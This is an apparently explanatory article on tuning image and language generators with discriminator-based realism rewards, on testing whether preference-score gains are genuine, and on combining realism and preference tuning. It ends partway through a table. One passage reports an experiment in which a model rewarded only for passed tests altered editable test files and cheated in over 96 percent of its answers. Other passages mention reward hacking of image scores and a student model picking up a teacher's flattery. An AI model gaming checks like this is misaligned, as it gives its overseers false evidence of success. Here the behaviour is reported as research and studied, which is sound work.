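Real photographs rarely show hands with six fingers, so a reward for realism also discourages them. But human writing often contains factual errors and bad arguments. Suppose 30 percent of the human answers in a reference set contain an error, compared with 20 percent of the base model's answers. If the discriminator can detect errors, its ideal logit is log(0.3/0.2) ≈ 0.41 for a wrong answer and log(0.7/0.8) ≈ −0.13 for a correct one.

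With a perfect discriminator, the reward favours mistakes because the model was already more accurate than the people it is copying. Ideal tuning at λ = 1 raises the model's error rate from 20 to 30 percent, the rate in the human text, and at λ = 5 raises it to 79 percent.

A language model should copy people's mistakes when its purpose is to predict what they will say, but not when it is giving medical advice. *GLARE* (2026), for example, trains a language model to continue meetings, using what the participants actually said as the positive examples. Its forecasts should include the poor arguments that people are likely to make.

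Even when the human examples are correct, a discriminator may learn their style but not what makes them correct. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 22,000 human bug fixes. A discriminator reward alone taught it to make small edits, as human programmers do, but didn't improve the share of programs that passed their tests. Rewarding only passed tests improved accuracy, but the model often rewrote the whole program.

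VARL multiplies the two rewards, so a program that fails its tests gets 0 and one that passes gets the discriminator's probability that a human wrote it. Accuracy rose from 50 to 65 percent, while the edits stayed close in size to human edits. Tests were used for both the reward and the accuracy measure, but the evaluation used different programming problems. The reward did not explicitly include edit size.

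RARO improved correctness without such a check, so discriminators can improve more than style. Its critic could reason about the answer and compare it directly with the expert's, whereas VARL's discriminator scored one program at a time. Short mathematical answers also leave little room for style to vary. Testing RARO's critic on the bug-fixing data would help show which of these differences matters.

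The two rewards can also correct each other. In another experiment, Damani and colleagues gave a model arithmetic problems along with test files it could alter to pass. When training rewarded only passed tests, the model cheated in more than 96 percent of its answers, even with a KL penalty. VARL cheated in about 1 percent, although 10 percent of its demonstrations contained cheating. True accuracy, measured with the original test files, which the model couldn't change, rose from 20 to 60 percent.

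Stories have no tests, so the researchers used a language model to judge whether each story was better than a human one. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2 to 22 percent. This evaluation was more independent because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged the stories during training, while GPT-5.5, with a different prompt, judged them in the final evaluation. Training on the judge alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10 percent of human stories. The discriminator helped to limit this drift towards traits the judge rated highly.

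For this task, the discriminator reads summaries of each story's plot, style and tone. When it read the full stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories swung up and down during training. Like DRL's frozen image features, the summaries direct the discriminator towards the properties that the developer wants to match.

### Choosing whose writing to copy

The choice of demonstrations can reintroduce the human preferences that labels would have supplied. Damani and colleagues took their human-written stories from Reddit and kept those with high comment scores, so readers' votes influenced the reward. Cai and colleagues suggest highly upvoted Stack Exchange answers as another source of expert demonstrations. Voters may favour accuracy, but they may also favour confidence or agreement with the community.

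A student model trained to match a teacher model's answers also picks up the teacher's habits. GAD rewards students for resembling GPT-5-Chat, including in tone and answer length. If the teacher flatters users, a student can learn to do the same, even if its developers collect no preference labels.

Developers sometimes want demonstrations to express particular values. Wiliński and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write separate answers for adults and children, then trained a discriminator for each audience. The discriminators could learn how the two sets of answers differed, but the standard for what was suitable for a child came from the researchers and GPT-5.1.

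## How to check that preference gains were not trained in

Researchers who tune a generator with a discriminator still tend to judge the result with preference reward models. Beltran-Velez and colleagues report that DRL raised the scores of four such models without training on any of them. If the rise comes from greater realism, developers can use real images to achieve some of what raters like without paying for preference labels.

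That conclusion holds only if the preference metric had no influence on tuning, directly or indirectly, and the higher score came from realism rather than another feature that raises the score. A developer can usually rule out influence by checking the training records. Finding out why the score rose is harder and takes extra measurements.

### DRL's scores on four held-out rewards

Beltran-Velez and colleagues used each model they had already tuned at λ = 10 to generate 50,000 images, 50 for every ImageNet class. They scored the images with ImageReward, HPSv2, Aesthetics v2.5 and PickScore. The table shows average scores before and after DRL.

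| Generator | Guidance | ImageReward | HPSv2 | Aesthetics v2.5 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiT | No | −1.252 → −0.486 | 0.197 → 0.224 | 3.149 → 3.362 | 19.140 → 20.086 |
| SiT | Yes | −0.584 → −0.309 | 0.233 → 0.242 | 3.473 → 3.533 | 20.153 → 20.383 |
| REPA | No | −1.187 → −0.562 | 0.200 → 0.223 | 3.185 → 3.386 | 19.240 → 20.044 |
| REPA | Yes | −0.622 → −0.415 | 0.230 → 0.237 | 3.456 → 3.508 | 20.094 → 20.292 |
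| JiT | No | −1.159 → −0.804 | 0.196 → 0.210 | 3.078 → 3.192 | 19.239 → 19.710 |
| JiT | Yes | −0.723 → −0.551 | 0.226 → 0.231 | 3.321 → 3.366 | 19.904 → 20.079 |
| RAE | No | −0.933 → −0.764 | 0.217 → 0.222 | 3.292 → 3.338 | 19.784 → 19.990 |
| RAE | Yes | −0.583 → −0.488 | 0.227 → 0.230 | 3.398 → 3.425 | 20.187 → 20.297 |

All 32 averages rose. Because the four rewards use different scales, Beltran-Velez and colleagues also divide each gain by the spread of the base model's scores:

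normalized gain = (r_DRL − r_base)/σ_base

Here r_base and r_DRL are the average scores before and after tuning, and σ_base is the standard deviation of the base model's individual image scores. If those scores follow a bell curve, a normalized gain of 0.5 means the average tuned image scores higher than 69 percent of the base model's images.

This number measures the size of a gain but not how certain it is. With 50,000 images per model, random variation between images adds an error of about 0.006 to the normalized gain, which is too small to explain the results. Variation between tuning runs could be larger, and one run per setting isn't enough to estimate it.

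ImageReward was trained with the Bradley–Terry formula, so differences in its scores can be converted into predicted rater choices. Without guidance, SiT's average gain is 0.77. If two images of the same class differ by that much, the formula predicts that a rater would choose the higher-scoring one about 68 percent of the time. For RAE's gain of 0.17, the figure is 54 percent. With guidance, the figures fall to 57 percent for SiT and 52 percent for RAE.

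The gains with guidance were generally between a quarter and three fifths as large as those without it. Guidance alone raised the untuned models' scores by more than DRL did in 14 of the 16 cases. The exceptions were ImageReward for SiT and REPA. A developer who already uses guidance should therefore expect a much smaller improvement than the one measured without guidance.

The gains mostly grew with λ up to 20 and often shrank at 40. The one exception to the improvement was RAE, whose scores fell slightly at small values of λ. Its DINOv2 distance had fallen from 37.5 to 30.2 in a run at λ = 1, so its images can apparently move closer to real ones without scoring higher on the preference models.

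The agreement between the four rewards is also weaker evidence than it looks. PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward were all trained on people's choices between generated images, and the first two are both fine-tuned CLIP models, so all three may favor the same kinds of images. SiT and REPA share an architecture, so they aren't fully independent tests.

### How a preference gain can mislead

A higher preference score can fail to reflect a real improvement, or the improvement can come from human labels used earlier in the process. The table lists the main ways either can happen.

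| Source of the problem | Check |
|---|---|
| The metric was part of the training loss | List every network that supplied a score or a gradient during training |
| The metric helped to choose λ, the guidance strength or the checkpoint | Choose these with another measure, and publish the results for every setting |
| The metric shares a pretrained network or labels with something used in training | Trace each network and dataset to its origin, and add a metric with no shared parts |
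| Human preferences had already shaped the reference images or the base model | Document how people selected the references, and compare models that start from the same base |
| The metric favours something other than realism | Score real images, measure colour, run control experiments and ask people |

### Training and selection

DRL clearly passes the check on the training loss, because none of the four preference models supplied a score or a gradient.

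Choosing settings by a preference score is a weaker form of training on it. Suppose a developer makes five equally good models whose measured scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of s. The highest of the five scores will on average be 1.16·s above the models' true level. If the developer reports only that model, it will look like an improvement when there is none. If the models really do differ, choosing by score can also favour whichever one best exploits the metric's weaknesses.

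Beltran-Velez and colleagues chose λ = 10 using DINOv2 distance, and precision and coverage computed in the same features. If they had used preference scores, they would probably have chosen λ = 20, where most of the gains were larger. They also published the scores for all five values of λ, so readers can see that the gains don't depend on a single setting.

The guided results are harder to interpret because Beltran-Velez and colleagues tuned the guidance strength separately for every generator and reward. Four scores in one row of the table can therefore come from four different guidance strengths. The base and tuned models went through the same search, which should cancel most of the resulting bias. The search may have changed the size of the gains, but it didn't create them, because the tuned models scored higher than their base models at every guidance strength tested, except for RAE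 at small λ.

### Shared networks

Even a metric that wasn't used in training can depend on a network that was. If the discriminator's encoder can't tell a malformed hand from a normal one, a metric built on the same encoder will probably miss the fault too. An unusual pattern that raises the discriminator's logit may also raise the metric's score. For example, GAN-RM builds its discriminator on CLIP, and PickScore is a fine-tuned CLIP model, so a rise in PickScore is weaker evidence for GAN-RM than for DRL.

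The next table applies this check to the main measures in the DRL experiments.

| Measure | Network behind it | Did DRL's reward use this network? | What the measure helped to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 distance | DINOv2 | Yes | λ and guidance |
| DINOv3 distance | DINOv3 | No | λ and guidance for its own best results |
| SigLIP distance | SigLIP | No | λ and guidance for its own best results |
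| FID | Inception | No | λ and guidance for its own best results |
| ImageReward | BLIP | No | Guidance |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | No | Guidance |
| PickScore | CLIP | No | Guidance |
| Aesthetics v2.5 | SigLIP | No | Guidance |

The discriminator used DINOv2's features, so a fall in DINOv2 distance shows only that tuning improved what the reward measures. Distances in DINOv3, SigLIP and Inception features are better evidence that the images became more realistic, because those features were held out from the reward. SigLIP and Inception are the more independent checks, since DINOv3 is the successor to DINOv2 and may fail to detect some of the same flaws.

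REPA and RAE had already used DINOv2 features in their original training, so SiT and JiT are cleaner tests of whether a DINOv2 reward improves a generator trained without those features. This earlier use of DINOv2 doesn't give DRL access to any preference labels.

A metric can be independent of the training in one experiment but not in another. Aesthetics v2.5 runs on SigLIP, so it would not be fully independent for the models that Beltran-Velez and colleagues tuned with a SigLIP discriminator. Shared labels cause the same problem as shared networks. PickScore can't independently judge a model trained on Pick-a-Pic's pairs, because PickScore was trained on them too.

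### Preferences in the references or the base model

Preferences can enter training through the reference images. For RealAlign, Chen and colleagues used PickScore to select 512 reference photographs and then reported PickScore as one of their results, so the metric wasn't held out even though it never appeared in the training loss.

HPSv3 has a less obvious connection through the photographs, which came from HPDv3, the preference dataset used to train it. The table shows how much two methods improved Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the DrawBench prompts.

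| Metric | Gain from DPO on human labels | Gain from RealAlign |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | +0.28 | +0.38 |
| ImageReward | +0.18 | +0.29 |
| UnifiedReward | +0.17 | +0.16 |
| HPSv3 | +0.76 | +2.74 |

RealAlign gained 3.6 times as much as DPO on HPSv3, but only 1.6 times as much on ImageReward. We would expect this difference if HPSv3 had learned to give high scores to the kind of photograph that HPDv3 contains. HPSv3 may also be better than the other metrics at recognizing realistic images. Repeating the experiment with photographs from an unrelated collection would help distinguish these explanations.

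A base model can also have learned preferences from human labels. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues applied RealAlign to a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that DPO had already tuned on such labels. They correctly compared the result with the DPO model, because a comparison with the original Stable Diffusion would have included the human labels' contribution in the gain.

DRL's preference gains were probably not trained in, because its references were its generators' own training data and the four base models had not been preference-tuned.

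### Metrics that rise for other reasons

The DRL results therefore pass most of the checks for hidden influence. It is less certain that the scores rose because the images became more realistic.

In the artifact test by Hong and colleagues, HPSv2 did no better than chance, so DRL's gain on HPSv2 is weak evidence that the tuned models generate fewer malformed objects. ImageReward picked the image without artifacts more often, so DRL's gain on ImageReward is somewhat better evidence.

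Switching to an image quality metric may not solve the problem. DeQA, which Chen and colleagues used to measure quality, scored the clean image higher in 104 of the test's 202 pairs, and MANIQA, another quality metric, did so in only 80. These metrics may detect blur or noise well but miss errors such as an extra limb.

A human evaluation by Mao and colleagues shows that a preference score can follow people's judgements only loosely. The table compares their two versions of Adv-GRPO.

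| Reward in tuning | Rise in PickScore | Aesthetics wins against untuned model |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore, retrained during tuning | 1.08 | 72.6% |
| DINOv2 discriminator | 0.20 | 72.4% |

Training on PickScore raised PickScore about five times as much as training on the discriminator-based reward did, yet people liked the results of the two methods about equally often. PickScore would have been a very poor guide to which method people liked more, even allowing for the uncertain number of judgements. A small gain on a held-out metric may reflect as much real improvement as a large gain on a metric used in training, so the two gains aren't directly comparable.

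Preference scores also don't measure variety, because each image is scored separately. A generator can therefore raise its average score by making fewer kinds of image, which may explain part of the rise at large λ. For REPA and RAE, none of the four feature distances was lowest at λ = 20, so any further rise in their preference scores between λ = 10 and λ = 20 probably didn't come from a closer match to the data.

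ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore scores depend partly on how well an image matches a prompt such as "a photo of a koala", so they can rise because the koala is more recognizable. That is an improvement, and it counts as realism when the references are photographs of koalas, but it is weak evidence that people find the picture attractive. Aesthetics v2.5, which doesn't use the prompt, rose by only 0.03 to 0.21 points on its scale from 1 to 10. Scoring the same images with the prompt "a photo" would show how much of the gains in the other three scores came from a better match to the class name, but Beltran-Velez and colleagues did not report this test.

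### Colour and brightness

Tuning on HPSv2 leads to oversaturated images, so colour is an obvious place to look for a metric's bias. Beltran-Velez and colleagues use five simple statistics. Each pixel has red, green and blue values (R, G and B) between 0 and 1.

- Brightness is the average of 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B over all the pixels in an image.
- Saturation is the average of (max − min)/max, where max and min are the largest and smallest of a pixel's three values.
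- Contrast is the standard deviation of the pixels' brightness.
- Colourfulness combines the spread and the average of two colour differences, as shown below.
- Whiteness is the average of each pixel's smallest value, which is high only when all three values are high.

The colour differences are rg = R − G and yb = (R + G)/2 − B. With σ for their standard deviations over the image and μ for their averages,

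colourfulness = √(σ_rg² + σ_yb²) + 0.3·√(μ_rg² + μ_yb²)

An orange pixel with R = 0.8, G = 0.4 and B = 0.2 has a brightness of 0.50, a saturation of 0.75 and a whiteness of 0.2. Mixing it half and half with white gives 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, which raises brightness to 0.75 and whiteness to 0.6 but lowers saturation to 0.33. Doing the same to every pixel in a picture halves its contrast and colourfulness. A washed-out style therefore produces a recognizable pattern across these five measures.

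The statistics should be compared with those of real images, because brighter or more colourful pictures may be more realistic if the base model's pictures were too dull. Beltran-Velez and colleagues averaged each statistic over 3,000 generated images per model, three for each class, and over 3,000 ImageNet validation photographs. They used the same starting noise for every model, which makes small changes easier to detect.

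The plots show the five statistics for the untuned models and for models after preference tuning, but not for models trained with DRL alone, so they can't rule out colour as a cause of the gains on the held-out rewards. Calculating the statistics for the DRL models would take very little computation. If the preference scores rose while the statistics moved towards those of the photographs, realism would remain a plausible explanation. If the statistics moved past those of the photographs, at least some of the gain would probably come from the metrics favouring certain colours.

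Averages can hide errors, though. A model that makes half its pictures too dark and the other half too bright can have the same average brightness as the photographs. Comparing the full range of values for each class would catch this.

A recolouring test could measure the effect of colour more directly. A developer would adjust the colours of the base model's images until their colour statistics matched those of the tuned model's images, without changing any shapes, and then score them again. If the recoloured images gained half as much as the tuned model did, colour could account for about half of the improvement. Beltran-Velez and colleagues did not try this test either. The test wouldn't detect a preference for centred objects or blurred backgrounds.

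### What real photographs would score

The simplest missing measurement is the score of real photographs. A developer can run the preference metric on held-out photographs, with the same prompts and the same number of images per class, and calculate

share of gap closed = (r_DRL − r_base)/(r_real − r_base)

where r_real is the photographs' average score.

Without guidance, DRL raised SiT's ImageReward score from −1.252 to −0.486. If real photographs averaged 0.2 (an invented figure), DRL would have closed 53 percent of the gap, as we would expect from a partial improvement in realism. If they averaged −0.7, the tuned model would have passed them by 0.21, and becoming more like the photographs couldn't explain that last 0.21 of the gain. If they averaged below −1.252, the untuned model's images would already outscore real ones, and the whole rise would need another explanation.

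In DRL's theory, with a perfect discriminator and λ = 1, the ideal tuned model has the same distribution of DINOv2 features as the real images. Any score that depends only on those features would have the same average for both, so tuning would close exactly 100 percent of the gap. At λ = 10, the ideal model overshoots the data and could easily score higher than the real images. A developer might still want the higher score, but shouldn't describe the excess as a gain in realism.

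This test is more useful for ruling out explanations than for confirming them, because images could match the photographs' average score without being realistic. For example, a preference for strong colour could raise the score by the same amount while malformed objects remain.

Beltran-Velez and colleagues did not report preference scores for real images. They could have obtained them just by running the four reward models on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs they already had for their feature distances. The photographs should have the same size, crop and file compression as the generated images, because a metric may also respond to differences in these.

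Mao and colleagues use a similar test in Adv-GRPO. They treat generated images that outscore the reference images as a sign of reward hacking, but their references come from Qwen-Image. They also observed that existing reward models give low scores to many high-quality reference images, so real photographs may also score lower than a developer expects.

### Weak and shuffled discriminators

Control runs can show whether the gain came from what the discriminator learned about real images. One option is to shuffle the "real" and "generated" labels before training the discriminator. It then has no real pattern to learn, so its logit should be close to zero for every image and tuning should change almost nothing. If preference scores still rose, something else in the procedure would be the cause.

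A nearly flat reward is an easy control to pass, because it hardly changes the generator. A harder control would replace the discriminator with a random weighted sum of DINOv2 features, scaled so that its scores vary as much as the discriminator's logits. Tuning on it would change the images without using any information about photographs. The test needs several random rewards, because a single one might favour bright colours by chance. If the preference scores rose under most of them, the metrics would be responding to tuning itself.

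Reversing the sign of the real logit is another useful control. This reward pushes the generator away from photographs, so preference scores should fall if realism caused the original gain. All these control runs are proposals, and Beltran-Velez and colleagues reported none of them.

They did, however, tune REPA with several weak discriminators. They judged the results by feature distances and by looking at samples, but reported no preference scores. Scoring these models would need no further tuning. The Inception-based model barely moved closer to the data, so if it gained as much on ImageReward as the default model, greater realism would be a poor explanation for the gain.

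A new control run costs as much as any other tuning run, so a cheaper test is worth doing first. For the ideal tuned model, the average of any preference score m changes with λ at a rate equal to the covariance between m and the discriminator's logit r. For small λ, this gives

E_tuned[m] − E_base[m] ≈ λ·Cov_base(r, m)

A developer can calculate the right-hand side from images that the base model has produced. Dividing it by the standard deviation of m gives the normalized gain λ·ρ·σ_r, where ρ is the correlation between the two scores and σ_r is the standard deviation of the logit. For example, if ρ = 0.1, σ_r = 2 and λ = 0.5, the predicted gain is 0.1 standard deviations of m. The calculation should compare images within each class, because tuning doesn't change how many images of each class the developer requests.

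The developer can also use the same images to check whether colour links the two scores. They would use the five statistics to predict the preference score, subtract that prediction from the actual score, and recalculate the covariance. If the covariance almost disappeared, the two scores would be related mainly through colour. The approximation is unreliable at λ = 10, where the generator has moved far from the base model, but it could still indicate which explanation is worth a more demanding test.

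### Asking people two questions

None of these measurements can fully replace human judgement. Beltran-Velez and colleagues did not report a human evaluation of DRL. To show how the images look, they provide scores from the four reward models and sample images generated from matching starting noise. In those samples, shapes become sharper and objects more coherent as λ increases. Readers can judge the samples themselves, but a few pages of images aren't enough to calculate a win rate.

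Asking people only which image they prefer would bring back the original problem, because their answers would mix realism with taste. Mao and colleagues asked their 12 evaluators separately about aesthetics (visual appeal and composition), alignment (fit to the prompt) and quality (fidelity, coherent structure and freedom from artifacts). The separate questions gave different results, with the PickScore version of Adv-GRPO winning on aesthetics but not on quality.

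Quality in that sense is close to realism, but an evaluator can call a polished illustration high quality even if it looks nothing like the reference data. A test of DRL could instead show people a set of real photographs from the class and ask which of two generated images could more easily belong in that set. Another group would see the same pairs without the photographs and say which image they like more. Separate groups matter because people who find an image attractive may call it realistic for that reason alone.

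If DRL works as its theory suggests, the tuned model should win clearly on realism, though its advantage on liking could be smaller. A clear win on liking with no advantage on realism would suggest that DRL had made the images more attractive for another reason. Pairing generated images with real photographs would also show how much room for improvement remains.

About 800 independent judgements per question would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a true win rate of 55 percent. If each judgement takes 15 seconds, which is a guess, the two questions would take less than seven hours of raters' time. The method still wouldn't depend on preference labels, as long as developers don't use the answers to choose another model and then report the same answers as that model's result.

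### A protocol for testing the claim

1. Before tuning, name the preference metrics to report and a separate measure for choosing the settings.
2. List the networks, datasets and filters behind the base model, the references and the discriminator. Mark any metric that shares a part with them as not held out.
3. Choose λ, guidance and the checkpoint without looking at the preference scores. Publish the scores for every λ, and repeat the chosen run with at least three random seeds.
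4. Score the base model, the tuned model and held-out real images in the same way, both with and without guidance.
5. Report recall, coverage and the five image statistics next to the preference scores.
6. Calculate the covariance between the discriminator's logit and each preference score, then tune with a shuffled discriminator and with several random rewards.
7. Ask one group of people about realism and another about liking.
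8. Credit the gain to realism only if the scores move towards those of real images, the control runs don't reproduce the gain, and people judge the tuned images to be more realistic.

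## Preference training after realism training

A discriminator reward can make malformed dogs rarer in generated pictures, but it can't show which of two equally realistic pictures a customer would prefer. A developer who wants pictures that are both realistic and well liked therefore still needs a preference reward. Beltran-Velez and colleagues suggest using DRL first and then preference tuning.

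### One score with two jobs

A developer who tunes the base model on a preference score uses that one score both to correct the generator's errors and to match people's tastes. Strong tuning corrects many errors that weak tuning leaves in place, but it also pushes the images towards whatever else raises the score, such as brightness. If DRL has already corrected most of the errors, weak preference tuning may be enough.

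Suppose that 60 percent of the base model's images and 90 percent of the DRL model's images are well formed, and that 10 percent of each model's images are too bright, whatever their form. A preference score gives an image 1 point if it is well formed and 0.5 if it is too bright. Ideal tuning of the DRL model at a preference strength of 1 raises the well-formed share to 96 percent and the too-bright share to 15 percent. The base model needs a strength of 2.8 to reach 96 percent well formed, and at that strength 31 percent of its images are too bright.

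The formula for the ideal tuned model shows what the two stages do together. If r is the discriminator's logit, s is the preference score, and λ_D and λ_P are their strengths, the final distribution is

p(x) ∝ p_DRL(x)·exp(λ_P·s(x)) ∝ p_base(x)·exp(λ_D·r(x) + λ_P·s(x))

In theory, tuning in two stages gives the same result as tuning once on the weighted sum of both rewards. The benefit comes from the discriminator's information about real images. The order of the stages matters only because training is imperfect in practice.

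### Tuning on ImageReward from two starting points

To test the idea, Beltran-Velez and colleagues tuned all four of their generators on ImageReward, starting either from the base model or from the DRL model trained at λ = 10. They used preference strengths of 1, 10 and 40 and the same adjoint matching procedure as before. Each run lasted 5,000 steps instead of 3,000, because the runs from the base model had not quite converged at 3,000.

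They then plotted each model's HPSv2 score against the five brightness and colour statistics described earlier, with the averages for ImageNet photographs as a reference. A good method gives a high HPSv2 score with little drift in these statistics. For all five statistics, the models that started from DRL scored higher on HPSv2 at comparable drift.

The sample images show the trade-off more directly. After weak tuning from the base model, JiT's dog still had a malformed face, REPA's scorpion had a shell-like body and SiT's bus had a distorted chassis. Stronger tuning fixed some of these faults, especially for JiT and REPA, but made the pictures noticeably brighter and whiter. Tuning from the DRL model produced coherent shapes at all three strengths and kept the colours more natural.

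DRL reduced the drift but probably didn't eliminate it. Beltran-Velez and colleagues write that, in the larger set of samples in their appendix, images become brighter and more distorted as preference tuning gets stronger, and they don't exempt the DRL models.

The advantage also held with classifier-free guidance at a strength of 2 and with Aesthetics v2.5 in place of HPSv2. Beltran-Velez and colleagues say DRL has the best trade-off in nearly every plot. They count ImageReward as a held-out reward in these plots, but it was the training reward, so only the HPSv2 and Aesthetics v2.5 results are independent of the training score.

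### Was the comparison fair?

The DRL models started with higher preference scores. Before preference tuning, SiT scored 0.224 on HPSv2 with DRL and 0.197 without it, both measured without guidance. The DRL models would therefore be higher on the plots even if preference tuning added the same amount to both. A developer may care only about the final result, but showing that DRL makes preference tuning itself more effective would require a larger gain from the second stage in the DRL models, or the same gain with less drift.

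The smaller drift in brightness and whiteness is some evidence for that claim. The invented example above doesn't account for it, because there the same preference strength brightens both models equally. One possible explanation is that the base model's brighter images also tend to be better formed, so rewarding good form also makes images brighter. DRL leaves fewer malformed images, which would weaken this effect.

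The DRL models also trained for 3,000 more steps. For SiT, the discriminator and both tuning stages took roughly 540 GPU-hours, compared with about 320 for preference tuning alone. Extra steps on ImageReward might have helped the base model, although its runs were already close to convergence at 3,000 steps. More training would probably have raised both its score and its drift, so the trade-off wouldn't necessarily have improved.

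The KL penalty also differed, measuring distance from the base model in one case and from the DRL model in the other, so the same preference strength let the DRL models end up further from the original generator. Anchoring both to the base model wouldn't have been a better test, because the ideal result would then have been the same from either starting point, and the penalty would have pulled the DRL models back towards their old errors.

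A fairer control would also train the base model in two stages. The model would train on ImageReward for 3,000 steps, then for another 5,000 with the anchor reset to the model from the first stage. If DRL still had the better trade-off, the extra steps and the new anchor couldn't explain it. A single run on the weighted sum of both rewards would test whether the order matters. Beltran-Velez and colleagues report neither experiment.

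### Is HPSv2 an independent judge?

HPSv2 was not used in the preference tuning, but it may share some of ImageReward's biases. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that ImageReward and HPS generally rank pictures of White people highest. Optimizing images for either score also made people of other races look White.

An experiment on inpainting, where a model fills in a missing part of a picture, shows how closely the two scores can move together. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) generated 16 candidates for each picture, used a reward model to choose the best and worst, and trained the inpainting model BrushNet on these pairs with DPO. The table shows the results on the EditBench test set.

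| Reward model that chose the pairs | ImageReward score | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | −1.30 | 23.08 |
| ImageReward | −0.38 | 23.47 |
| HPSv2 | 0.13 | 23.74 |
| PickScore | −1.36 | 22.93 |

Training on either ImageReward's or HPSv2's choices raised both scores, while training on PickScore's choices lowered both. A rise in HPSv2 after tuning on ImageReward is therefore weaker evidence than a rise in PickScore would be. However, the pattern depends on the generator, since PickScore's choices raised both scores slightly with FLUX.1 Fill, a different inpainting model.

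Shen, Yuan and colleagues also found that HPSv2 gives higher scores to images with bright lighting, rich detail and vivid colour, while PickScore tends to do the opposite. *Step Back to Move Forward* (2026) similarly reports that tuning image generators with HPSv2.1 led to exaggerated highlights, while tuning with PickScore led to darker tones. A bias towards brightness should have raised the scores of the base model's over-bright pictures, yet the DRL models still scored higher at comparable brightness, so this bias can't easily explain their advantage.

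The two models do not share every bias. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that HPSv2.1 and PickScore give higher scores to more attractive faces, and that ImageReward has this bias to a much smaller degree. Adding PickScore to the plots would be a simple improvement, since Beltran-Velez and colleagues already used it to evaluate DRL. The experiment had no human raters, and adding them would be better still.

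### More reward, worse pictures

Beltran-Velez and colleagues also tried to strengthen the effect of preference tuning at sampling time with autoguidance. The original method steers a model away from a weaker version of itself, such as an earlier checkpoint. Here, the weaker version was the model before preference tuning. As in the earlier experiment with DRL at λ = 40, the sampler adds w times the learned velocity change to that model's velocity, so w = 2 doubles the change.

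Values of w above 1 generally gave the highest rewards and the worst image fidelity. When w was large enough, the images became very bright and white. For REPA, the highest average brightness was about 0.6 with classifier-free guidance and about 0.7 with autoguidance. Models that started from DRL still had the better trade-off between reward and fidelity, but a developer who chose settings by reward alone would have ended up with some of the worst images.

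Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, explain why w acts like a reward strength. If p_before and p_after are the model's distributions before and after preference tuning, then near the end of sampling the combined velocity steers towards the distribution

p_before(x)^(1−w)·p_after(x)^w

If preference tuning reached its ideal result, p_after is proportional to p_before·exp(λ_P·s), and the autoguidance expression becomes p_before·exp(w·λ_P·s). Doubling w therefore has the same effect as doubling the preference strength λ_P, so autoguidance at w = 2 on a model tuned at strength 40 would ideally match tuning at strength 80.

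This is exact only at the end of the path, because adding noise to the combined distribution doesn't generally give the same result as combining the two noisy distributions. Jin and colleagues checked it on a one-dimensional example with two peaks, where the samples closely matched the prediction. They also report that larger values of w made images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 more detailed and attractive, and cite rising PickScores as support. A rising score isn't enough to establish that the images improved, as the over-bright pictures from the DRL experiment show.

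A developer can also train once and weaken the preference tuning afterwards by choosing a w between 0 and 1 based on the images, though each sampling step then needs predictions from both models.

### Correcting the preference reward instead

A developer can also leave out the discriminator and try to remove the preference reward's biases, and a simple way to do this is to combine several reward models. Shen, Yuan and colleagues chose their training pairs by the average ranking of nine models and had GPT-4 rate the results. For BrushNet on the BrushBench test set, the rating rose from 79.4 to 82.2. It reached 82.7 when they used PickScore alone to choose the pairs, and 79.9 with HPSv2 alone. For FLUX.1 Fill, HPSv2 alone worked better than PickScore alone, and the average ranking came close behind HPSv2.

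Averaging reward models is thus a safe option when nobody knows which one suits a generator. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) suggests that averaging works because the models' biases cancel. Biases can cancel only if they differ, so a bias that most of the models share will remain.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) object in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* that mixing rewards only balances one bias against another. Their method, Semantic Relative Preference Optimization (SRPO), uses one reward model to score each image twice, with contrasting words added to the prompt. The reward is the difference between the two scores.

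The method relies on reward models such as HPSv2 and PickScore, which turn the image and the prompt into vectors and multiply them. If f(x) is the image's vector, and C₁ and C₂ are the vectors for the two versions of the prompt, the reward is

f(x)·C₁ − f(x)·C₂ = f(x)·(C₁ − C₂)

Subtracting one score from the other cancels anything that adds the same amount to both. In an invented example, a glossy picture scores 0.31 with "realistic photo" added to the prompt and 0.32 with "CG render". A plainer picture scores 0.29 and 0.25. The glossy picture scores higher under "realistic photo" alone, partly because gloss adds 0.05 to its score under either prompt. Subtracting the "CG render" score leaves the glossy picture with −0.01 and the plainer one with 0.04.

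The subtraction does not remove biases that depend on the added words. If the reward model associates "realistic photo" with a reddish tint, tuning will still favour that tint. Subtraction can also weaken the reward for matching the user's original prompt, because both versions contain it. If the text encoder just added the vector for the extra words to the vector for the prompt, the prompt would cancel out and the reward would no longer measure whether the image matched it. Real encoders do not combine text this simply, and SRPO can also weight the two scores unequally to keep part of the ordinary reward.

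SRPO's reward and DRL's linear discriminator are both weighted sums of an encoder's features. DRL learns the weights from real and generated images, while SRPO derives them from a choice of words and so needs no reference images. But SRPO's reward doesn't estimate how common each kind of image should be, so it doesn't indicate when the images have become realistic enough.

### SRPO's human evaluation

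Shen, Li and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1 as the reward model and compared SRPO with four methods that use the ordinary HPSv2.1 score. ReFL and DRaFT-LV backpropagate the reward through only the last part of sampling. DanceGRPO scores groups of images. Direct-Align, which SRPO also uses as its optimizer, adds known noise to a finished image and then uses that noise to recover the image in one step. This lets it train at early noise levels too.

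Ten trained annotators and three experts took part in the evaluation. It covered 500 prompts, with five annotators for each, and used a four-level scale from "fail" to "excellent". The table shows the percentage of "excellent" ratings.

| Method | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall | HPSv2.1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned FLUX.1-dev | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.3 | 0.289 |
| ReFL | 5.5 | 6.6 | 3.1 | 0.298 |
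| DRaFT-LV | 8.3 | 9.7 | 4.7 | 0.296 |
| DanceGRPO | 5.3 | 8.5 | 3.7 | 0.297 |
| Direct-Align | 5.9 | 8.7 | 3.9 | 0.294 |
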